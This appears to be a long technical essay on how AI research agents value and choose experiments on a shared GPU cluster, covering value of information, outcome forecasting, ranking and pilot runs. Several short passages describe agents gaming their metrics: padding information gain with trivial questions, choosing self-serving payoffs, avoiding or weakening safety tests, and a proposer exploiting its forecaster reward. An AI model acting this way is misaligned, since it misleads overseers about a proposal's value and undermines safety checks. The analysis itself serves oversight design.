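*Practical optimal experiment design with probabilistic programs* (2016) calculated the expected information gain of 933 possible versions of a well-known psychology experiment by Medin and Schaffer, in which people sort objects into two categories. The best version would supply about 0.12 bits per participant, compared with 0.04 for the original, which ranked near the bottom third. Medin and Schaffer had looked for an object that people would put in different categories depending on which of the rival theories was right. They found one, but the predicted difference was small,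 and the remaining objects revealed little. A research agent can make the same mistake by concentrating on one striking comparison and ignoring what the rest of the experiment could show.

The simulation by Arxidin and colleagues also fits this case. Their agents only had to diagnose an improvement, and no later choice depended on the diagnosis, so information gain per unit of cost was a reasonable score. A high score shows that an agent can design an efficient diagnosis, but not whether anyone would build a better model as a result.

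Another advantage of information gain is that an agent can't raise it by exaggerating what a successful result would be worth. But the agent can raise it by adding trivial questions. If it adds the question of whether the weights grow or shrink, the experiment may supply another bit without using more cluster time and look several times as informative. Somebody other than the agent should choose the question, and the calculation should cover only the hypotheses relevant to it.

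For most proposals on a shared cluster, value of information is a better measure than information gain, because the laboratory runs the experiment to make a choice. Rough payoffs are usually good enough. If the experiment is worth far more than the GPU-hours it uses under every plausible set of payoffs, more precision won't change the reviewer's decision. Information gain suits research without a listed decision. That research should preferably have its own share of the budget, because bits can't be converted into GPU-hours.

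#### Building tools

Both measures can undervalue work that makes later experiments possible. For example, building a better benchmark reveals nothing about Muon and changes no decision on its own, so it scores zero on both.

Hassoon and Dredze (2026), in *Capability-Gated Planning*, prove that the loss from this can be arbitrarily large for a planner that ranks actions by the information it can obtain within a fixed number of steps. With the same 55/45 test but a prior of 0.5, a laboratory would need about 136 independent runs, on average, to become 95% sure whether Muon helps. Suppose the laboratory could instead build a benchmark, using as much cluster time as 20 of those runs, and then settle the question with one run. The better plan takes the equivalent of 21 runs, but an agent that looks only one step ahead never starts it, because each weak test offers a little information and building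 the benchmark offers none.

An agent can solve any particular case by looking further ahead, but Hassoon and Dredze show that any fixed limit on how far it looks can fail if the chain of tools is longer. They constructed their examples to expose the problem and do not claim that long chains are common in real research. To avoid this problem, an agent should propose the tool together with the experiments that need it and value them as a package.

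### Who sets the payoffs

In the optimiser example, doubling the gain from a successful adoption raises the value of the test from 1,560 to 2,160 GPU-hours, while doubling the loss from a bad one lowers it to 720. If the agent that wants the GPUs also chooses these payoffs, it can justify almost any request. The person responsible for the large training run should set them, because they will make the decision and bear the loss if it goes wrong. The same payoffs should then apply to every proposal about that run.

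Safety findings are valued in the same way, by the losses they could prevent. Suppose a new training method gains 10,000 GPU-hours if it is sound, but has a 1% chance of teaching the model to deceive its users in a way that would emerge only after release. The laboratory estimates the loss from such deception at 400,000 GPU-hours, counting retraining, withdrawal of the product and harm to users. A test flags 80% of deceptive models and 5% of sound ones.

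Without the test, the laboratory would adopt the method, for an expected payoff of 5,900 GPU-hours. After a flag, the probability of deception is 14% and it should reject the method. The test is therefore worth 2,705 GPU-hours:

value of the safety test = 0.01 × 0.8 × 400,000 − 0.99 × 0.05 × 10,000 = 3,200 − 495 = 2,705

The safety test is worth much more than the optimiser test, although it supplies only 0.03 bits. Ferry (2023), in *Experimental Design for Operational Utility*, similarly concludes that in testing and evaluation generally, rough knowledge of something important can be worth more than precise knowledge of something unimportant.

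If someone leaves out the harm to users and enters a loss of only 6,000 GPU-hours, the laboratory's best choice is still to adopt the method after a flag, so the value of the same test falls to zero. Many people will reasonably object to measuring harm to users in GPU-hours, and a laboratory can instead set a fixed rule, such as rejecting any method that the test flags. But a fixed rule also changes what the experiment is worth to the team that runs it.

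Iqbal and Rainforth (2026), in *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers*, study experiments whose results someone else will act on or will trigger a rule that the experimenter can't change, such as a legal duty to act on a safety inspection. The standard theory guarantees that more information never hurts on average, but only if whoever uses it chooses the best action by the experimenter's own beliefs and payoffs. That guarantee can fail under a fixed rule. If the laboratory had to adopt Muon whenever a test came out positive, the 55/45 test would be worth −240 GPU-hours at the original prior of 0.3, so the laboratory would do better not to run it.

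The same thing can happen with safety tests. Suppose a team counts only its own GPU-hours, puts the loss from deception at 6,000, and must reject anything the test flags. By its own figures, the team loses 447 GPU-hours on average by running the safety test, not counting the hours needed to run it. The team, or an agent trained to save GPU-hours, then has a reason to avoid the test or to propose a version that is less likely to find anything. Iqbal and Rainforth point out that preferring less information is not irrational here. The laboratory should therefore let people outside the team set the losses from safety failures, and require the important safety tests instead of making them compete with the team's other proposals.

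Published results raise a related problem, because many people will use them in different ways. Iqbal and Rainforth suggest choosing the experiment that does best on average across the likely users, or the one with the least bad worst case across all plausible users. An agent that posts its findings to a forum shared with other agents faces a similar problem, because a careful reader may discount a noisy result that another agent would adopt immediately.

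### Measuring the value of agents' experiments

All the values so far are predictions, calculated as if the laboratory will make the best use of each result. But an agent might choose a valuable experiment and then misread the outcome. To measure how much experiments actually help, a tester needs to compare the agent's decisions with and without their results.

Regret is the value lost by choosing something other than the best available option, and it provides a common scale. Without a test, the laboratory keeps AdamW and misses a gain of 10,000 GPU-hours 30% of the time, for an average regret of 3,000 GPU-hours. This is also the most that even perfect information could save. With the 80/20 test, missed gains contribute 600 GPU-hours and bad adoptions 840, for an average regret of 1,440. The value of the test is the difference, 1,560 GPU-hours.

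*CrashGym* (Lu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) measured this reduction for AI agents in a simulated financial market. The market is about to crash, and the agent can either make a heavily indebted trader sell half its holdings early or post standing offers to buy. The better choice depends on what would drive the crash. In some trials the agent could first experiment on a laboratory copy of the market. It then chose a response for a second copy with different random events. The simulator ran both responses on that second copy, which showed exactly how much each one cost.

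The main test used 24 new markets and 48 decisions per condition. GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, had an average regret of 8.9 without experiments and 3.8 with them, in the simulator's units. The value of experimentation was therefore 5.1, with a 95% interval from 1.0 to 9.5. Luna's number of correct choices rose less sharply, from 30 to 37 out of 48, because counting correct choices does not reflect how large some of the avoided mistakes were.

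It is less clear that Luna learned much from the specific results. In a control condition, every experiment returned the same report, based on a different market, with the measured effects set to zero. Average regret still fell to 6.5, nearly half of the improvement seen with real experiments. The sample was too small to distinguish this fall from chance, or to show that the real experiments were better than the fake ones. Two other models were due to take the same test, but too many of their runs failed for a comparison. In an earlier exploratory study, all four models tested had lower average regret with experiments than without them.

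That earlier study also compared the agents with a simple program that saw the full laboratory outcomes of both responses and picked the better one. The program was right in 46 of 48 cases, with an average regret of 0.6, compared with 4.6 for Luna. Luna saw only summaries, so the gap does not measure its reasoning alone, but it shows that the laboratory runs contained far more useful information than Luna's decisions reflected.

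*CrashGym* does not test whether an agent can choose experiments under a tight budget. It offered only three experiments, one of which compared the market with itself, and allowed up to eight requests. Luna made 4.7 requests on average. Repeating a request returned the same report, so more than half of Luna's requests could not have given it new information about the two responses. The experiments were free, and the figure of 5.1 is a value before subtracting any costs.

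Applying the method to machine learning would also take a lot of compute. To measure regret over the choice of optimiser, a laboratory would have to train the large model twice, once with Muon and once with AdamW. It could do this routinely only for small models, or for past decisions where it already has results for both options.

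## Forecasting results before running anything

The estimated value of the optimiser test in the previous section depended on guesses about how likely Muon was to help and how often the test would be wrong. An agent that estimates the value of its own proposals has to supply such numbers for each one. It gets them from outcome forecasts, which are predictions of an experiment's result that it records before the experiment runs.

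Several research groups tested such forecasts in 2026. The best models do much better than chance, but their forecasts account for only about half of the variation between good ideas and bad ones. Records of past experiments improve the forecasts more than extra reasoning does.

### Forecasts without past results

*Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) uses 288 ideas for changing programs that tackle eight tasks from Kaggle, a website that hosts data-science competitions. The tasks included predicting taxi fares and identifying dog breeds from photographs. Each task started with a program that scored near the middle of the competition's leaderboard. Each of three models proposed four changes to that program, then two further changes to each of the four resulting programs, and wrote and ran the code itself. For half of the ideas,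 the researchers asked for a change that would look reasonable but lower the score, so that the outcomes would include both gains and losses. They dropped 19 ideas because of failed runs or missing predictions.

Five models then predicted the new score for each idea from the task, the current program and its score, the idea, and the exact code change. To compare tasks scored on different scales, Bansal and colleagues divided every change in score by the standard deviation of the changes on that task.

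| Forecaster | R² | Correct direction | Share of the best idea's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 82% | 70% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 78% | 64% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 76% | 62% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 72% | 42% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 69% | 36% |

R² is the share of variation that the forecasts and the outcomes have in common, from 0 (none) to 1 (all of it). It does not penalise forecasts for being too small across the board, as all five models' were. The last column estimates what an agent would gain by running only the idea it ranks highest out of many. If the outcomes follow a bell curve, and all gains count from the average idea, then:

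gain of the top-ranked idea ÷ gain of the best idea = √R²

A forecaster that explains half of the variation would therefore still capture 70% of the available gain.

The 82% accuracy on direction is less impressive than it looks, because someone who knew only whether each idea came from a request for an improvement or for a harmful change would have been right about 74% of the time. Ideas requested as improvements raised the score about two thirds of the time, and ideas requested as harmful changes failed to raise it about four fifths of the time. The forecasters were not told which request produced each idea, but part of their success may come from recognising ideas that the proposer expected to fail. A real queue contains only ideas that some agent expects to work, so their outcomes would probably be closer together and harder to tell apart.

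Accuracy also varied widely between tasks. Opus 5.5 had an R² of 0.94 on classifying toxic comments and 0.39 on dog breeds, while GPT-6 Astra ranged from 0.81 to 0.02. One dog-breed idea was to apply a tenfold stronger penalty to large weights in the initial classifier. Opus 5.5 predicted that the score would fall by 1.29 standard deviations, but it rose by 1.00. An agent that forecasts well on one project may therefore forecast poorly on the next.

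The three strongest models forecast better with more reasoning. Opus 5.5's R² rose from 0.35 at the lowest reasoning setting to 0.49 at the highest. Seeing the code as well as the idea also seemed to help these models, though most of the differences were within the margin of error. When two models each implemented the same 66 ideas, their results nearly matched on 58. Some of the exceptions were open-ended ideas that left choices to the implementer, which is another reason to complete every field of a proposal. Models showed no sign of being more optimistic about their own ideas.

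Each idea ran only once, so some of the error may be unpredictable noise. Jaffe and Sherburn estimated that noise in a sub-study of *TasteVal*. They took 1,173 experiments from 120 runs on four research tasks and asked models to predict each experiment's score from its description and the results of earlier experiments in the same run. They divided each error by the run's typical change from one score to the next and capped the result at 2.

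| Forecast | Average scaled error |
|---|---|
| Repeat the last score | 0.61 |
| Repeat the best score so far | 0.56 |
| Best models (approximate) | 0.41 |
| Noise floor | 0.21 |

Jaffe and Sherburn re-ran 24 experiments nine times each with new seeds to estimate how much forecasting error is unavoidable because of random variation between runs. Even a forecaster who knew the true average score of every experiment would have an error of about 0.21. Current models have closed roughly half the gap between the error from repeating the last score and that limit, or slightly over two fifths of the gap when measured from the better of the two naive guesses. The true limit may be higher than 0.21, because the re-runs did not capture differences in how a coding agent might implement the same description. If so, the models are closer to the limit than these figures suggest.

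Jaffe and Sherburn extrapolate that models will close 90% of the gap by October 2030. They assume a smooth trend since GPT-4 Turbo, so the date would be earlier if progress has recently accelerated.

### What past records add

An experienced researcher also remembers how similar experiments turned out. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how much this kind of memory helps in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*. They define a research world model as a language model that predicts what a proposed change will do in a given research setting. They assembled 2,653 experimental records from nine settings, which had taken 171,862 H100 GPU-hours to produce. Most of the settings involved training small language models from scratch, and the others covered fine-tuning for mathematics, reinforcement learning for code, and faster inference.

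Claude Opus 5 made the forecasts without any further training. In one condition, it read only a description of the setting and the proposed change. In the other, it also read records of earlier experiments from the same setting, each giving the change and the measured gain. Wang and colleagues scored the forecasts by rank correlation, which is 1 if the forecasts put the experiments in the right order and 0 if the predicted order is unrelated to the real one.

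Across five settings, the records raised the average rank correlation between forecasts and outcomes from 0.51 to 0.77. If both follow a bell curve, the share of pairs forecast in the right order rose from about two thirds to nearly four fifths.

The researchers then divided the candidates into groups of sixteen and let the forecaster choose three from each. Regret here is the gap between the best candidate in the group and the best of the three chosen.

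| Setting | Rank correlation without → with records | Regret without → with records | Standard deviation of repeated runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining (OLMo3-100M) | 0.62 → 0.90 | 0.0028 → 0.0007 bits per byte | 0.0054 |
| Diffusion language model | 0.46 → 0.78 | 0.0031 → 0.0005 bits per byte | not reported |
| Mathematics fine-tuning | 0.43 → 0.70 | 0.48 → 0.29 points | 0.59 |
| Reinforcement learning for code | 0.48 → 0.62 | 2.20 → 0.83 points | not reported |
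| Inference speed | 0.54 → 0.88 | 3.60 → 2.53 tokens per second | 0.56 |

Regret fell by an average of 58%, but the last column shows that for pretraining and mathematics it was already smaller than the variation between repeated runs before the forecaster saw any records. Each record comes from a single run, so the top result among sixteen candidates was partly due to luck. In reinforcement learning for code, the gain of 1.4 points is large enough to matter to a laboratory if it exceeds the noise there.

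A good overall ranking also does not guarantee a good top choice. On inference speed, the forecaster with records ranked the candidates better than a simple nearest-neighbour program (0.88 against 0.62), but the simple program had the lower regret, at 1.62 tokens per second.

#### How similar experiments can mislead

A new project has no records of its own, so Wang and colleagues also gave the forecaster 244 records from four pretraining settings and asked it to forecast results in a fifth. The average rank correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.73, and average regret fell by 52%.

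The nearest-neighbour program did badly here. It finds the past experiments whose descriptions most resemble the proposal and predicts their median gain. For a variant of the Muon optimiser in Nanochat, a small open-source language model, it found similar changes that had mostly helped in other settings, so it predicted a gain of 0.018 bits per byte. The variant actually made the model worse by 0.036 bits per byte.

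Nanochat's standard recipe already used Muon, so trying a variant of Muon there only modifies the existing optimiser, while in a recipe with a different optimiser it means replacing that optimiser. The two experiments can have nearly the same description but make different comparisons. Claude Opus 5, given Nanochat's recipe but no past records, predicted a loss of 0.035. Across all the Nanochat experiments, the nearest-neighbour program's choices were worse than random ones.

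#### Records compared with reasoning and model size

On the OLMo3-100M setting, raising Claude Opus 5's reasoning effort from low to maximum increased the rank correlation between its forecasts and the actual results from 0.61 to 0.65. Giving it records of past experiments while keeping effort low raised the correlation to 0.89. Wang and colleagues repeated the test with 13 models, and the weakest model with records (0.64) did slightly better than the strongest without them (0.62). A model cannot work out how this particular recipe responded to last week's changes just by reasoning for longer. Records also help with forecasting runs already under way. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* that showing a model related runs cut its error in forecasting the rest of a loss curve by 39%.

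Forecasts are much cheaper than experiments. Scoring sixteen candidates cost about $6.30 in model calls, while a typical experiment in the collection cost about $127 in GPU time. The records are expensive to produce, but a laboratory that runs experiments anyway only has to save the records in a usable form.

In *MLE-World*, Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026) used past results differently, by training a model on them. They started with Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with four billion parameters, and 497,056 programs that agents had written and run for 17 Kaggle tasks. Nearly 60% of those programs had crashed or run out of time. The trained model reads a new program and predicts what the terminal will display, including any error message and the final score.

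On 1,700 new programs, the predicted output matched the real output 77.9% of the time, compared with 41.1% for the best general-purpose model tested, a version of DeepSeek.

| Method | Validation score within 5% of the real one |
|---|---|
| MLE-World | 78.1% |
| Copy the score of the most similar past program | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek, without training on the logs | 18.6% |

Simple copying was three times as accurate as DeepSeek. Comparing MLE-World only with other language models would greatly overstate its insight, because much of its accuracy comes from predicting the usual scores for each task.

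This knowledge only partly transfers to new tasks. On three tasks that Ko and colleagues left out of the training data, the model's predictions matched the real output less often, at 53.3%, though still more often than DeepSeek's, at 42.1%. The model predicted every syntax error correctly but was weakest on timeouts, which require estimating the running time from the program and the size of the data. Timeouts waste far more GPU time than syntax errors, which usually end a run within seconds.

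### How forecasts go out of date

A forecaster that is accurate on past proposals may not stay accurate if the agent learns from its forecasts. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to propose better experiments and rewarded it according to results predicted by GPT-6 Sol, which had records of 100 real experiments to work from. They estimated that running all 25,600 proposals in a typical training schedule would cost more than $16 million.

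In one version, those records never changed. The forecaster correctly ordered 72% of pairs of new proposals early in training but only 37% by the end, which is worse than chance. The forecaster itself had not changed, but the proposer had learned to write the kind of proposal the forecaster overrated.

For example, the forecaster predicted that one change to Nanochat's optimiser would produce a gain of between 0.7 and 1.25 on the study's normalised scale, but the real result was a loss of 1.46. No real result was available to contradict the forecast while proposals were being made, so the change's share of the Nanochat proposals grew from 30% to 79%.

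In another version, Lin and colleagues periodically paused training, ran some of the proposals with the highest forecasts, and added the results to the records. After the first pause, the share of Nanochat proposals that made the optimiser change fell to 8%. The forecaster's accuracy on pairs stayed between 61% and 69% throughout.

Proposers achieved an average gain of 0.017 bits per byte on new tasks when their training included running the top-rated proposals as a check, compared with 0.011 when it included running a random sample. Training is about to reinforce the top-rated proposals, so errors in their ratings do the most damage. A laboratory that measures its forecaster's accuracy on old experiments should therefore measure it again on its agents' current proposals.

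### Numbers or pairwise choices

Researchers disagree about whether to ask a model to predict a candidate's score or to pick the better of two candidates. *AI Research Preference Models* (Foster, Al Omari and colleagues, 2026) uses comparisons because language models forecast scores unreliably in its early experiments. At each step, the agent wrote 15 candidate programs, and a knockout tournament of pairwise comparisons picked one to run. Over 20 machine-learning tasks, this raised the average score from 0.684 to 0.711, where 1 equals the best published result. With the tournament, the agent reached 0.684 in about 15 hours instead of 24.

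The individual judgments behind this improvement were only modestly accurate. On 1,000 pairs of programs from earlier runs, three frontier models picked the better one 65% to 67% of the time, and combining their reasoning raised accuracy to 69%. Showing the judging model more past solutions and their scores also improved accuracy. Earlier in the year, *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reported 61.5% accuracy on 18,438 pairs when the model had a checked report describing the data.

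Bansal and colleagues object that a pairwise choice does not show how much better one idea is than another. Their best forecaster's numbers would put about 75% of pairs in the right order, by the same bell-curve conversion as before. The pairs were too different for a fair comparison with Foster and colleagues' lower result. Half of Bansal and colleagues' ideas were meant to fail. Foster and colleagues compared programs descended from the same parent, and counted a program as better if further changes to it eventually led to a higher score.

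Comparing two candidates directly has an advantage in principle over forecasting each one's result separately. If a model is wrong about something the candidates share, such as the difficulty of the data, the mistake affects both sides of the comparison equally. In separate forecasts, the size of the mistake can differ, which can reverse the candidates' order.

Comparisons may therefore work better for similar candidates, but they don't give the agent everything it needs to calculate an experiment's value. Suppose one experiment needs 40 GPU-hours and another needs 400. The agent could know that the second will probably score higher without knowing whether the difference justifies 360 more GPU-hours, or whether either experiment is worth running. It needs numerical forecasts to estimate the probability that a result will cross the threshold at which the laboratory would change its decision.

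An agent can use numerical forecasts to decide which experiments are worth their GPU-hours, and direct comparisons to rank those with nearly equal forecasts. This takes fewer model calls than comparing every pair. Sixteen candidates would need 120 pairwise judgments, while sixteen numerical forecasts may leave only three or four pairs that need a direct comparison.

### A forecasting procedure

Before making a forecast, the model should be given records of past experiments, starting with those from the same project. Each record should contain the original recipe, the change and the result, since the nearest-neighbour program went wrong on Muon by ignoring the recipe. The records should include experiments that failed or made no difference, because otherwise the model has no evidence of how often similar ideas fail.

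The agent should then ask for a median and a range. The result is equally likely to fall above or below the median, and it has a 10% chance of falling below an 80% range and a 10% chance of falling above it. In the complete Muon proposal, for example, the forecast saving is 7% at 520 million parameters, with an 80% range from −3% to 17%. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve, its standard deviation is about 7.8 percentage points, and the saving has about a 60% chance of reaching the 5% threshold. Muon's overall chance of success in the proposal is only 45% because the result also had to meet two other conditions.

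The agent should check its ranges against real results. About eight in ten results should fall inside their 80% ranges. If only five in ten do, the ranges are too narrow, and the probabilities the agent calculates from them will be too close to 0 or 1.

The medians need a comparison with a naive baseline, such as repeating the best score so far or copying the most similar past result. A simple measure is:

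skill = 1 − (forecaster's average error ÷ baseline's average error)

A skill score of zero means the forecaster is no better than the baseline, and a negative score means it is worse. In Jaffe and Sherburn's sub-study, the best models would have a skill of about 0.27 against a baseline that repeats the best score so far. Because of the noise, even a perfect forecaster would reach only about 0.62. If an agent's skill on a project is close to zero, the laboratory should rank that project's proposals some other way.

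Once its forecasts have proved fairly reliable, the agent can skip experiments whose results are predictable. If the 80% range for Muon's saving ran from −12% to 1%, the chance of reaching 5% would be about 2%. Even a perfect test would save only about 130 GPU-hours on average in the planned run of 100,000, so it would not be worth using 400 GPU-hours to run one.

Ko and colleagues tested a version of this rule. Their agent ran a program only if MLE-World's confidence in its prediction was low, and otherwise assumed the prediction was correct. This cut execution time by 30% to 40% across five search methods, with no clear loss in the final scores. As an exception, the agent always ran any program whose predicted score was the best so far. A laboratory should keep that exception, because Lin and colleagues found that the highest predicted scores can be the most misleading.

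Skipping experiments that are forecast to do poorly carries a different risk, because nobody finds out when such a forecast is wrong. An agent that followed Opus 5.5's prediction for the dog-breed classifier would have skipped a change that worked and never learned of the mistake. The laboratory therefore needs to run a few of these experiments anyway.

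## Ranking candidates, running pilots and stopping early

Ranking proposals by estimated value per GPU-hour and working down the list can lead to a poor selection, even when all the estimates are correct. Suppose a cluster has 1,000 GPU-hours free, and an agent has submitted the 400-hour optimiser test along with four other proposals, whose figures are illustrative.

| Proposal | Value | Cost in GPU-hours | Value per GPU-hour |
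|---|---|---|---|
| Data filter | 900 | 150 | 6.0 |
| Optimiser test | 1,560 | 400 | 3.9 |
| Longer context | 2,400 | 800 | 3.0 |
| Learning-rate schedule | 300 | 100 | 3.0 |
| New tokeniser | 400 | 350 | 1.1 |

An agent working down the list picks the data filter and the optimiser test, which leaves 450 GPU-hours. That is too little for the longer-context experiment, so the agent adds the learning-rate schedule and the tokeniser instead. Those four experiments are worth 3,160 in total. Running only the data filter and the longer-context experiment would be worth 3,300 and leave 50 GPU-hours free.

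The loss here is about 4%, but it can be far larger. Suppose one experiment takes 10 GPU-hours and is worth 100, and another takes 1,000 and is worth 9,000. The small one has the better ratio, but an agent that runs it first has 990 GPU-hours left and can't run the large one. The loss is always less than the value of the first experiment that doesn't fit, so the ratio rule works well when every proposal is small compared with the budget. When some are large, a program can find the best combination. Five proposals have only 32 combinations, and standard methods handle hundreds of proposals in seconds.

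Proposals usually arrive over time, so the agent can't compare every combination in advance. The laboratory can instead set a minimum value per GPU-hour and approve the proposals that exceed it. In this example the minimum should be about 3. The data filter and the optimiser test are well above it, the two experiments with a ratio of 3.0 are right at it, and the tokeniser experiment is below it. The tokeniser experiment returns slightly more than 1 per GPU-hour, but it would displace work that returns almost three times as much.

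### Overlapping experiments and batches

Adding up values assumes that the experiments answer separate questions. Suppose the agent proposes the optimiser test twice, with different seeds. Each test alone is worth 1,560, but the pair is not worth 3,120. If the results disagree, the probability that Muon helps returns to 0.3 and the laboratory keeps AdamW. It adopts Muon only if both are positive:

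value of both tests = 0.3 × 0.8² × 10,000 − 0.7 × 0.2² × 6,000 = 1,920 − 168 = 1,752

The extra test adds only 192 and uses another 400 GPU-hours. An agent that values the two proposals separately would approve both. The agent should instead recalculate the value of each remaining proposal after every approval, because two proposals can overlap like this even if they are worded quite differently. Recalculating can also raise a proposal's value, as with the two 55/45 tests that were worth something only together.

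If the agent runs the tests one after the other, the value of a repeat depends on the first result. If that result is negative, a repeat can't change the decision. If it is positive, a repeat is worth 505 GPU-hours, because a negative second result would prevent a doubtful adoption.

| Plan | Average value | Average GPU-hours used | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 1,560 | 400 | 1,160 |
| Two tests at the same time | 1,752 | 800 | 952 |
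| A repeat only after a positive result | 1,752 | 552 | 1,200 |

Running both at once therefore wastes an average of 248 GPU-hours compared with waiting, so it makes sense only if getting the answer sooner is worth more than those hours. When a cluster can run several experiments at once, each one in the batch should be worth running whatever the others show. The repeat should also be worth more than the other queued experiments that could use its hours. At a price of 3 per GPU-hour, a repeat worth 505 would not justify its 400 hours, which come to 1,200.

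### Searching for a single winner

Often several ideas compete for one role, such as the training method for the next large model. The economist Martin Weitzman solved a version of this problem in 1979. In his version, each idea is a closed box, and opening it has a known cost and reveals a prize. The searcher can open as many boxes as they like but keeps only one prize.

*Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (Beyhaghi and Cai, 2023) repeats an example from Weitzman. Box A costs 15 to open and holds either 55 or 100, with equal probability. Box B costs 20 to open and has a 20% chance of holding 240; otherwise it is empty. The searcher should open B first, even though A has a higher average prize, a lower cost and a better ratio of average prize to cost.

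Weitzman's rule gives each box a reservation value, the prize a searcher would need to have in hand already for opening the box to be no better than stopping:

average amount by which the prize exceeds the reservation value = cost of opening

For A, the reservation value is 70, because 0.5 × (100 − 70) = 15. For B it is 140, because 0.2 × (240 − 140) = 20. The searcher then follows three steps:

1. Open the box with the highest reservation value.
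2. Compare the best prize so far with the reservation values of the boxes that remain.
3. Stop if the prize is higher than all of them. Otherwise return to the first step.

Opening B first yields 78 on average, after costs, and opening A first yields 75. A's best prize, 100, is below B's reservation value of 140, so a searcher who starts with A always opens both boxes. A searcher who starts with B finds 240 a fifth of the time and can then stop without opening A. It makes sense to try long shots early because a bad result loses only the opening cost and a very good one ends the search.

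An agent that plans just one experiment ahead misses this. In an example from *The Gittins Index* (Scully and Terenin, 2025), a searcher already holds a prize of 10 and can open two boxes at a cost of 1 each. One has a 50% chance of holding 14, and the other has a 20% chance of holding 18. If the searcher could open only one, the 50% box would be better, with an average gain of 1.0 after costs against 0.6. With both available, starting with the 20% box yields 11.4 on average after costs, compared with 11.3 for starting with the 50% box. The difference is small here, but Scully and Terenin point to cases where it is arbitrarily large.

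*Cost-aware Bayesian Optimization via the Pandora's Box Gittins Index* (2024) proves that the rule is still optimal under a budget that has to hold only on average, provided the agent multiplies each experiment's cluster time by a suitable constant before calculating the reservation values.

#### Where the rule fails

Weitzman assumed that the boxes are unrelated, that the searcher must open a box before taking its prize, and that the searcher receives no reward until the search ends. All three assumptions often fail in laboratories. A result on one optimiser changes the forecast for similar ones. A laboratory can adopt a method without testing it, as it would have adopted Muon at a prior of 0.5. It can also start using one improvement while the search for others continues. According to *A more general Pandora's rule?* (2015), Weitzman warned that the rule could fail if a research project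 yielded part of its reward early.

Some of these failures are mild. When testing is optional, finding the best plan is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every large case quickly. But Beyhaghi and Cai report that deciding in advance which candidates must be tested before adoption achieves at least 80% of the best possible value. Related candidates are harder to handle, because if their values can depend on each other in any way, no fast method can guarantee any fixed fraction of the value the best preset order would achieve. The rule therefore suits a shortlist of quite different ideas better than a list of twenty learning rates.

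### Repeating a run or trying something new

Agents rely on rules of thumb, look a short way ahead and replan after each result because there are too many possible sequences of experiments and results to consider them all. If each of 20 candidates can be untested, successful or unsuccessful, there are 3²⁰ possible situations, or about 3.5 billion. With 40 candidates there are about 12 quintillion, even before counting repeat runs or partly finished ones.

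The best-known way of looking one step ahead is the knowledge gradient. It is the value of information from a single extra run, applied to choosing the best of many candidates. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization* (2018) explains how to calculate it by simulation:

1. Choose a candidate and draw one possible result for it from the agent's current beliefs.
2. Update the beliefs as if that result were real, and note the highest estimated payoff among all candidates.
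3. Repeat this many times, average the highest payoffs, and subtract the highest payoff before the run.

The agent does this for each candidate and compares the answers with the cluster time each run would take. *Finite-time Analysis for the Knowledge-Gradient Policy* (2016) notes that the method is optimal when only one run is left and is certain to find the best candidate eventually if runs are unlimited. Between these extremes, like any one-step method, it can reject a run that would be valuable only as part of a series.

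The knowledge gradient treats a repeat as one more possible run, so an agent can use it to decide whether to repeat an experiment or try a new one. *Review on Ranking and Selection* (2020) discusses it for this problem of dividing a fixed number of noisy measurements among several alternatives.

Suppose one run is left before a laboratory must choose a training recipe. The true effects of new recipes vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.008 in the loss, and seed noise has the same standard deviation. Recipe A's only run showed an improvement of 0.012. Half of the variation in single results is noise, so the best estimate of A's true improvement is 0.006. Nobody has tried recipe B. If everything follows a bell curve, the value of the last run, in thousandths of a unit of loss, is:

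| When the laboratory will switch recipes | Repeat A | Try B |
|---|---|---|
| For any improvement | 0.04 | 0.42 |
| Only if the improvement exceeds 0.005 | 0.86 | 0.42 |

In the top row, trying B is worth ten times as much as repeating A, because a repeat would change the decision only if it made A look worse than the existing recipe, which is unlikely. In the bottom row, switching to A takes effort, and A is only just good enough to justify it. A slightly disappointing repeat would reverse the decision, so repeating A is worth twice as much as trying B.

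An agent should therefore repeat a run when the result is close to the point where the decision would change, and before building on the result. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), agents rewrite the program that runs their own research, and each accepted rewrite becomes the baseline for the next. One lucky result can make a worse program the baseline and set back the search that follows. A one-step calculation misses this damage because it counts only the current choice.

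Lucky first results are common. *Athanor* (2026), which describes agents that improve language models after pretraining, compares repeat evaluations of 23 saved models. For 19 of them, the first score was higher than the average of the later ones. The agents probably chose to re-evaluate models that had scored well, and some of those scores were lucky. Only the evaluation was repeated, so these results don't include the variation that retraining a model with a new seed would add.

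Running more seeds reduces only the error that varies between runs. If the optimiser test gives the wrong answer because the model is too small, repeats will give the same wrong answer, and the GPU-hours would be better used on a larger model.

### When a pilot run pays

A pilot run is a small, cheap version of an experiment that helps the laboratory decide whether to run the full one. Suppose the full run costs 800 GPU-hours and has a 20% chance of returning 6,000. Its average return is 1,200, for a net gain of 400. A 50-hour pilot comes out positive for 80% of the ideas that would work and 20% of those that wouldn't. If the laboratory runs the full experiment only after a positive pilot:

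net gain = 0.2 × 0.8 × 6,000 − (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2) × 800 − 50 = 960 − 256 − 50 = 654

The agent cancels the full run after 68% of pilots, which saves an average of 544 GPU-hours but loses 240 because some of the cancelled ideas would have worked. The pilot would therefore be worth running even if it used up to 304 GPU-hours, more than a third of the full run.

With rates of 60% and 40%, the same pilot lowers the net gain to 318. The laboratory would lose more from cancelled good ideas (480) than it saved on bad ones (448), even before counting the pilot itself. It would do better to ignore a negative result, because the idea would still have a 14% chance of working and the full run breaks even at 13%. The pilot would then change no decisions, and the net gain would be 350, still less than without a pilot.

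This calculation prices a GPU-hour at 1. On a crowded cluster, where each hour displaces other valuable work, weaker pilots become useful.

| Plan | Average return | Average GPU-hours | Net at a price of 1 | Net at a price of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full run without a pilot | 1,200 | 800 | 400 | 0 |
| 80/20 pilot | 960 | 306 | 654 | 501 |
| 60/40 pilot | 720 | 402 | 318 | 117 |

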